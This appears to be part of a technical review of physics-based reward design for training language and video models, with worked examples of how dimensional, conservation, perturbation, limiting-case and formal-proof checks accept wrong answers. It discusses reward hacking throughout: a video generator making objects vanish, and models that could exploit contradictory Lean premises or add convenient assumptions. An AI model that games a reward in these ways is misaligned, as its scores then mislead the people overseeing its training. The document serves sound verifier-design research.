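A reward term called "dimensional consistency" can mean very different things. Suppose a question asks for the kinetic energy of a 1 kg ball after a 20-metre fall. The correct answer is 196 joules. For each term, the table gives a wrong response that would satisfy it.

| Term | What it tests | Wrong response that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensional consistency (Yang) | The program recognises the unit names | "300 s" |
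| Symbolic form (Yang) | One fraction is readable | Any answer, if the working includes ½ as a fraction |
| Conservation (Yang) | The answer is within 5 per cent of the required value | "190 J" |
| Unit (*Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*) | The stated unit matches the reference | "300 J" |
| Dimensional consistency (Yao and colleagues) | The formula has the dimension of the target | 2mgh |

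Yang's result is therefore evidence against rewarding the presence of units and fractions, but it is little evidence about dimensional analysis itself. A true dimensional check would have rejected "300 s" but accepted "300 J", so correcting the code would not remove the basic problem for numerical answers.

A developer can find such gaps before training by writing a few deliberately wrong responses and scoring them. Yang's 42.0 example does this with only eight responses.

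### Rewarding a physical check alone

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on a dimensional or conservation check alone. *S1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for scientific questions with images, gives unit consistency as an example of a rule its reward can include, but the reward still depends mainly on whether the answer is correct. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* rewards solutions that stay physically consistent under controlled changes, but combines this with a second reward that compares the model's physical premises with the correct ones. The prediction that a language model trained on a physical check alone would drift towards consistent but wrong answers is still untested.

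The closest experiment is on video. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, trained a video generator on scenes of falling, thrown and sliding objects. In all of these the acceleration should be constant, so the velocity should change by the same amount from each frame to the next. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the velocities in three successive frames, then

v₃ − 2v₂ + v₁ = 0

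The researchers estimated the velocities from the movement of pixels and penalised any departure from zero. Like other physical checks, this one accepts many wrong results, such as a ball that falls at half the normal acceleration or an empty scene.

When the researchers trained on this check alone, the generator reduced the penalty by driving the velocities to zero, and objects vanished from the videos. Adding a second reward, which they call mass conservation, prevented this. The table shows the percentage improvement over the generator before this training, with negative numbers for a decline.

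| Reward | Position error | Velocity error | Acceleration error | Average of five measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant acceleration only | 3.9 | 2.0 | 23.8 | 8.1 |
| Mass conservation only | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Both | 12.4 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 9.8 |

A developer who looked only at the average scores would have missed the failure. With the acceleration check alone, all five measures improved, and the acceleration error fell far more than it did with both rewards. The overlap between the generated and true objects improved by 5.6 per cent, so the objects can't have vanished from every video, but Le and colleagues do not report how often they did.

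The second reward's name is also misleading. The reward compares the visual features of each generated video with those of a simulated video of the correct motion, and doesn't measure mass or check whether a total is conserved. It kept the objects in the scene, but it relied on the simulated video as a reference.

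## Physical rewards that test more than consistency

A reward needs more information than dimensions and conserved totals to reject answers that are consistent but wrong. Researchers have taken this information from computer algebra, numerical solutions, worked answers and a system's known behaviour in special cases. Most of these sources require some of the reference material that physical checks were meant to replace.

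### Checking programs combined with a judge

In *QuantumQA*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models on quantum mechanics with a reward that combines 12 checking programs and a learned judge. Some programs test algebra and arithmetic, while others test physical rules, such as the rule that the probabilities in a quantum state cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

A language model first extracts the numbers, matrices or formulas to test from the response. The programs then return a result for mathematical correctness and another for physical consistency. Each result v is 1 for a pass, −1 for a violation and 0 if the program could not run. The judge, a smaller model trained to imitate the scores of two larger ones, gives each property a score s between 0 and 1. The fused score is

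λ(v) + (1 − λ(v)) · s

where λ is 1 after a pass, 0 if the program could not run, and a small positive number after a violation. The total reward is a weighted sum of these scores and a judged score for following instructions, with weights that the reward model sets for each response.

The table shows the fused score when the judge's score is 0.8. The paper does not give the value of the small number, so the table uses an assumed value of 0.05.

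| Program's result | λ | Fused score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1 | 1.00 |
| Could not run | 0 | 0.80 |
| Violation | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Under this formula, a violation scores slightly higher than a check that never ran, so any penalty for breaking a physical rule has to come from the judge's score or the learned weights.

The formula also does not use the judge's assessment when an answer passes the tests, even if the answer is wrong. In one problem, the task is to find how the operator a, which removes a photon from a cavity, changes with time when the light has angular frequency ω. The correct answer is a(t) = a(0)e^(−iωt). The published log lists two tests for this problem. One checks that aa† − a†a stays equal to 1, and the other checks that the evolution is unitary, meaning that it preserves total probability. The wrong answers a(0)e^(+iωt) and a(0)e^(−2iωt) satisfy both conditions, so they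 would get full marks for mathematics and physics even if the judge noticed the mistake.

The training worked well overall. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for Qwen3-8B on problems that need a multi-step derivation. Another language model, Qwen3-Max, did the grading, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with those of human experts on such problems.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
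| None | 0.512 |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 0.621 |
| Then reinforcement learning with a general preference model | 0.600 |
| Then reinforcement learning with the full reward | 0.680 |
| Full reward without the mathematics programs | 0.636 |
| Full reward without the physics programs | 0.640 |
| Full reward without the score for following instructions | 0.654 |
| Full reward with fixed weights | 0.645 |

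Removing the physics programs lowered performance by 0.040, which suggests that they helped. But removing the score for following instructions, which has nothing to do with physics, also lowered performance, by 0.026. Each version has only one result, so it is hard to tell how much of these differences came from chance variation between training runs.

Qu and colleagues also asked people to classify the errors in solutions to 100 problems without knowing which model had written each one. Between fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, logical and physical errors fell from 41 to 28, while calculation errors went from 11 to 10.

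Of 500 responses, 309 failed the programs' checks, but the judge passed 158 of those. Qu and colleagues regard most of the 158 as sound reasoning with a small slip or an unreadable format, and say that rewarding them keeps useful attempts in training. That may be right, but they did not compare the 158 with correct answers, so some could be persuasive mistakes that the reward would reinforce.

### Scoring a solution against a numerical reference

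A graded reward can separate a nearly correct solution from a useless one. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, trained models to write programs that solve differential equations for waves, heat, fluids and similar systems. The verifier runs each program on hidden test cases and multiplies three factors:

R = V · exp(−E/0.05) · exp(−D/2)

- V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in an array of the right shape, and 0 otherwise.
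- E is the relative error between the program's solution and a hidden reference solution.
- D is the relative difference between the residuals of the two solutions, where the residual measures how far a solution departs from the equation.

The second factor equals the probability of passing a test whose tolerance is drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 per cent. It is 0.82 for a solution with a 1 per cent error, 0.37 for a 5 per cent error, and 0.14 for a 10 per cent error.

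Comparing the residual with the reference's residual makes sense because even a good numerical solution departs slightly from the exact equation, but the third factor is weak on its own. For the travelling wave in the convection equation, a field of zero has no residual, so D is 1 and the factor is 0.61. A solver with twice the reference's residual also gets 0.61, even if its solution is accurate. A wave that moves at the right speed but starts a few grid points out of place has the same residual as the reference, so its factor is 1.

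The accuracy factor penalises both wrong solutions. A field of zero has an error of 100 per cent, which reduces the reward to about two billionths.

Cai and colleagues did not report a run that rewarded the residual without accuracy, so their results cannot show whether a model trained that way would learn to return trivial solutions. They compared rewarding V alone with rewarding V and accuracy together. The table includes both runs and their main result, which used all three factors. It gives the percentage of test cases that a 7-billion-parameter model solved to within 1 per cent, on the eight types of equation used in training and on ten new ones.

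| Reward | Training equations, one try | Training equations, eight tries | New equations, one try | New equations, eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program runs | 58 | 76 | 3 | 21 |
| Program runs, accuracy | 71 | 84 | 10 | 33 |
| Program runs, accuracy, residual | 68 | 83 | 11 | 57 |

Adding accuracy helped on all four measures. Adding the residual made almost no difference on the training equations. The rise from 33 to 57 per cent on new equations could come from success on just two or three more of the ten. The third row also comes from a separate part of the paper, and the runs may have differed in other ways.

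The model trained on V alone (first row) still solved most of the cases it was trained for, even though a program that returns an array of zeros satisfies V. This is probably because fine-tuning on 2,048 examples of working solvers had already made the model much more likely to write real solvers than trivial ones. That explanation fits the earlier theory that training tends to favour the most common accepted answer.

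Reinforcement learning with the full reward raised the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model's first-try success on new cases from 14 to 21 per cent, but the share of cases it solved within eight tries fell from 60 to 50 per cent.

This method needs a reference solution for every test case. A computer can produce these without human graders, but only if a reliable solver for the equation already exists. The reward is therefore useful for teaching a model to write solvers, but it can't verify an answer to an equation that existing methods can't solve.

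### Running the answer again with different inputs

A formula applies to many situations, so a verifier can change an input and test whether the output changes correctly. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* uses such tests as part of a reward meant to discourage what it calls modelling drift, in which a model silently changes the problem it is solving. In one example, a model misread the shape of a track and calculated a negative value for the square of a speed. It then set the electric field to zero to remove the contradiction and never corrected its misreading of the track.

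The model has to write its response in two parts. The first lists the objects, conditions, governing laws and plan. The second gives the calculation as simplified code, which a small language model translates into Python. The reward is

0.4 × premises + 0.4 × tests + 0.2 × answer

The premises score measures how closely the first part matches a worked solution, including whether the response applies the right laws to the right quantities and states the necessary assumptions. The tests score is the share of automatic tests that the Python program passes. These tests come from a library of 147 physical laws and check whether relations such as energy conservation hold, whether the steps agree with each other, and whether the output responds correctly when an input changes.

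One of the paper's examples shows why a verifier needs more than one kind of test. A ball enters a quarter-circle track of radius R at speed √(gR) and leaves it at a point O. Gravity removes mgR of energy and an electric field adds 2mgR, so the speed at O is √(3gR). In a wrong response, the vertical forces are said to cancel, leaving the speed at √(gR).

This response fails the energy test because the kinetic energy should have risen by mgR. It passes the perturbation test, which raises R by 10 per cent, adjusts the starting speed to match, and checks that the final speed rises by a factor of √1.1, or about 5 per cent. Both √(3gR) and √(gR) rise by that factor. The later steps also agree with the wrong speed, so the response passes two of the three tests in the simplified checker that the paper prints for this problem.

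In this case the perturbation test repeats a dimensional check, because any speed that depends only on g and R must be a number times √(gR). A perturbation test can catch errors that a dimensional check misses when the problem contains a dimensionless group. For example, the force that balances a lever is F₁d₁/d₂, so lengthening the first arm, d₁, should increase the answer. The swapped formula F₁d₂/d₁ has the right dimension but fails the test because its answer decreases. A formula with the wrong numerical factor still passes, because a constant factor doesn't affect proportional changes.

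The table gives the percentage of sub-questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly on two physics benchmarks.

| Reward | PhysReason | PHYSICS |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 18.5 |
| Answer only | 32.8 | 19.2 |
| Answer and premises | 44.0 | 25.1 |
| Answer and tests | 45.3 | 25.7 |
| Answer, premises and tests | 47.9 | 29.0 |

The full reward's gain on PhysReason is much larger than the variation between runs, since three runs with different random seeds scored 47.3, 47.9 and 49.1. The differences among the last three rows are less certain, because the PhysReason test has only 120 problems and the PHYSICS test has 99.

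Part of the gain over the answer reward may come from the training data. Before reinforcement learning, the models in the last three rows were fine-tuned on solutions rewritten in the two-part format, while the answer-only model was fine-tuned on the originals. The researchers tested this with another reward, in which a language model graded each response against the worked solution. A model trained with this reward after fine-tuning on the rewritten solutions still scored 32.9 per cent on PhysReason, so the format alone does not seem to explain the result. Without any fine-tuning, the full reward reached 37.3 per cent and the graded reward 31.4. The researchers did not test the answer-only reward on PhysReason with the rewritten solutions or without fine-tuning.

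The tests also gave the model more to learn from. With the answer reward alone, all eight responses got the same reward in 29.9 per cent of groups. Adding the tests reduced this to 9.3 per cent. Yang's unit and format bonuses also separated wrong answers from each other, but mostly by presentation, whereas the tests rank responses by how much of the problem's physics they got right.

The tests still reject some correct responses and pass some wrong ones. The paper reports that they fully rejected 4.9 per cent of the correct responses that ran, and gives a false-positive rate of 15.8 per cent, which it does not define precisely. If that rate is the share of wrong responses that pass every test, the tests are far stricter than a dimensional check that catches 2 per cent of errors. On that reading, if a model is right 60 per cent of the time, passing every test would raise the chance that its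 answer is correct to nearly 90 per cent.

The most common false positive occurs when a model makes an error after the last tested step. In one case, a model correctly calculated the two frequencies that mark the edges of a circuit's resonance, and its code correctly computed the difference between them. It got full marks on the tests even though its final answer gave the difference as R/(2L) instead of R/L, where R is the resistance and L the inductance.

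In the opposite case, a correct solution for a gas cycle failed four of nine tests because it counted work done on the gas as positive, while the tests counted work done by the gas as positive.

These mistakes matter more here than in Yang's reward, because the final answer counts for only 0.2 of the total score. A response with a wrong answer but perfect premises and tests can score 0.8, while one with a correct answer scores at most 0.6 if its code crashes. Code crashed in 11.8 per cent of all responses in training, so a model could gain more from writing code that runs reliably than from correcting its final answer.

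The tests cost only about half a US cent per problem to write, but they depend on existing solutions because the program that writes them reads the worked solution and the target answer to decide which relations to test. The method gets more information out of a reference solution than an answer reward does.

### Limiting cases and known values

In a limiting case, an input takes a special value for which the correct result is obvious. Six of the ten slips in Stokes' formula passed the dimensional check. The correct formula for the speed at which a ball sinks is

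v = 2(ρₛ − ρ_f)gr²/(9μ)

If the ball and the liquid have the same density, the ball should not move. Checking this case rules out the formula with a plus sign and the one that leaves out the liquid's density, because both predict that the ball sinks. It doesn't rule out the formula with the densities swapped, since ρ_f − ρₛ is also zero. Checking a steel ball in glycerine catches that error, because the ball should sink and the swapped formula predicts that it would rise.

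A wooden ball is an even better test because it should rise in glycerine, but all three wrong formulas predict that it sinks. The table shows the results, with a ball of 1 mm radius in the last column.

| Slip | Equal densities: no motion | Steel sinks | Wood rises | Steel sinks at 10.2 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 4/9 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Coefficient 1/18 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
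| Densities swapped | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Plus instead of minus | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Liquid's density left out | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Diameter used for radius | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The two wrong coefficients and the diameter error pass all the tests of direction because they only multiply the speed by a constant. The verifier needs a known value of the speed to catch them. Such a value is easier to get than a reference formula, because an experimenter can time a sinking ball without knowing Stokes' formula. A developer could therefore use measurements to train models on problems whose formulas nobody has derived.

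The result of a perturbation test can depend on what it compares. Suppose the test makes the glycerine slightly denser and checks whether the predicted speed of the steel ball decreases. The formula with the plus sign predicts a higher speed and the one with the dropped term predicts no change, so both fail. The swapped formula predicts that the ball still moves upwards, but more slowly. It passes if the test compares only speeds and fails if the test also compares directions.

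A model in training could find wrong formulas that satisfy the limits. For example, the correct formula multiplied by ρₛ/ρ_f has the same dimension, still gives zero for equal densities, and still predicts that steel sinks and wood rises. But it predicts 63 mm/s for the steel ball, about six times the true speed. By the pi theorem, any positive function of the density ratio could replace ρₛ/ρ_f. Programs that build unit constraints into the formulas they write can also choose any such function.

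One measured speed would show that this formula is wrong, but a model with access to the measurement could adjust a coefficient to fit it. The measurement should stay hidden from the model, and a second one with a different ratio of densities would make an accidental match much less likely.

The verifier should also test the whole formula, not its individual parts. The formula is correct with the coefficient 2/9 and the radius, or with 1/18 and the diameter, but wrong if these pairs are mixed. A program that looked for 2/9 would reject the correct version that uses 1/18.

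Someone has to choose the limits for each problem. For a textbook formula this is easy, but in research the behaviour at a limit may be part of the question. A mistaken limit would also make the verifier reject correct answers.

### When no wrong answer passes

A verifier that checks against the exact answer can reject every wrong one, but such a reward still has limits. *BeamPERL* (2026) used one to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems about loaded beams. The model's first-try accuracy rose by 66.7 per cent, but it failed when the supports were in new positions. The most robust version came from the middle of training, not the end.

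Suppose, for example, that a 10-metre beam rests on a support at each end, with a 6-kilonewton load 4 metres from the left end. The turning effects about the left support must balance, so the right support carries 6 × 4/10 = 2.4 kilonewtons. The left support carries the remaining 3.6.

If the right support moves to 8 metres from the left end, the distance in the balance equation changes from 10 metres to 8, and each support carries 3 kilonewtons. A model that has learned to divide by the length of the beam still answers 2.4 and 3.6 kilonewtons. These forces have the right units and add up to 6 kilonewtons, so they pass a dimensional check and a check on the total force.

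If every beam in training has its supports at the ends, dividing by the beam's length gives the same answers as dividing by the distance between the supports. Both rules earn full marks from an exact answer reward, so the reward can't favour the correct one. Even though it accepts no wrong answers on the training problems, it accepts a method that will give wrong answers for beams whose supports are elsewhere.

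This may also explain why the robustness declined late in training. Once the model solves most training problems, further updates can make it rely more on features that those problems share, without lowering the reward. A developer would need a separate set of problems with different supports to notice the decline and choose an earlier version.

Training on beams with varied supports would help, whereas checking the same answers more precisely would not. It would also help to add a perturbation test that moves a support and solves the problem again. Cai and colleagues similarly run each program on hidden cases with different starting conditions and physical constants.

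### Paying bonuses only for correct answers

Another remedy is to give physical bonuses only when the final answer is correct. All four responses in Yang's example group are wrong, so each would get zero, and training would no longer reinforce the badly wrong answer of 42.0.

But the model learns nothing from such a group, so this rule removes the extra signal that made physical bonuses attractive.

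For some checks, the conditional bonus has no effect. A sound dimensional check accepts every correct formula, so every correct response gets the same bonus. If the bonus is 0.15, correct responses score 1.15 and wrong ones score 0. After normalisation, the advantages are the same as with an answer reward alone.

The bonus can change training only if some correct responses fail to earn it. This may be useful when the check examines the steps of a derivation, because the bonus can favour a sound derivation over a lucky guess. But it also means that the check's mistakes can affect the rewards for correct responses.

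Suppose all 16 responses in a group are correct, and 12 state their units in a form the program recognises. Those 12 score 1.15 and the other four score 1. The 12 get an advantage of +0.58 and the four get −1.73, so training strongly discourages four correct answers over a detail of notation. If the reward depended only on the answer, all 16 would get an advantage of zero. If the procedure subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, the advantages shrink to about +0.04 and −0.11.

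A conditional bonus is therefore safer than an unconditional one, but it needs a reference answer for every problem. A developer who has those answers can already reward correct answers directly, so the bonus has to improve the derivations enough to justify the added risk. Moya and colleagues propose auditing a sample of accepted responses, which needs fewer reference answers.

### Formal proofs and their premises

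A proof assistant that tracks units, such as Lean, offers the strictest test of a derivation. A wrong factor or sign breaks the proof even when the units agree, so a completed proof is a better reward than a line-by-line dimensional check.

A formal proof can also remove the need for a reference answer. The problems in *Lean4Physics* state the result to prove, so their writers have to know it. A developer could instead specify the physical laws and the given quantities, then ask the model to propose a formula and prove that it follows from them. The developer would have to require a formula in terms of the given quantities, because otherwise the model could answer a question about the speed v by proving that v = v.

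Lean still does not check whether the premises are correct. If the developer omits rotational energy from the premises for the solid ball rolling down a ramp, Lean accepts √(2gh) and rejects the correct speed, √(10gh/7).

Contradictory premises are more dangerous. Suppose a 2 kg cart moving at 3 m/s sticks to a 1 kg cart at rest, and the developer mistakenly includes a premise that the collision conserves kinetic energy. Conservation of momentum gives a final speed of 2 m/s, while conservation of kinetic energy gives about 2.4 m/s. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that the carts move at 100 m/s. A model that exploited this flaw could earn the reward for any answer.

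The developer can rule out a contradiction by finding one set of values that satisfies all the premises. That doesn't show that the premises describe the right problem, since the rolling ball's equations are still consistent when they omit its rotational energy.

If the model writes the premises itself, it can make a problem easier by adding a convenient assumption or assuming the result. Lean cannot compare the premises with the original question, which is written in words, so this needs a separate check. The premises score in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* is one such check, but it relies on a language model to extract the premises and on a worked solution to supply the correct ones.
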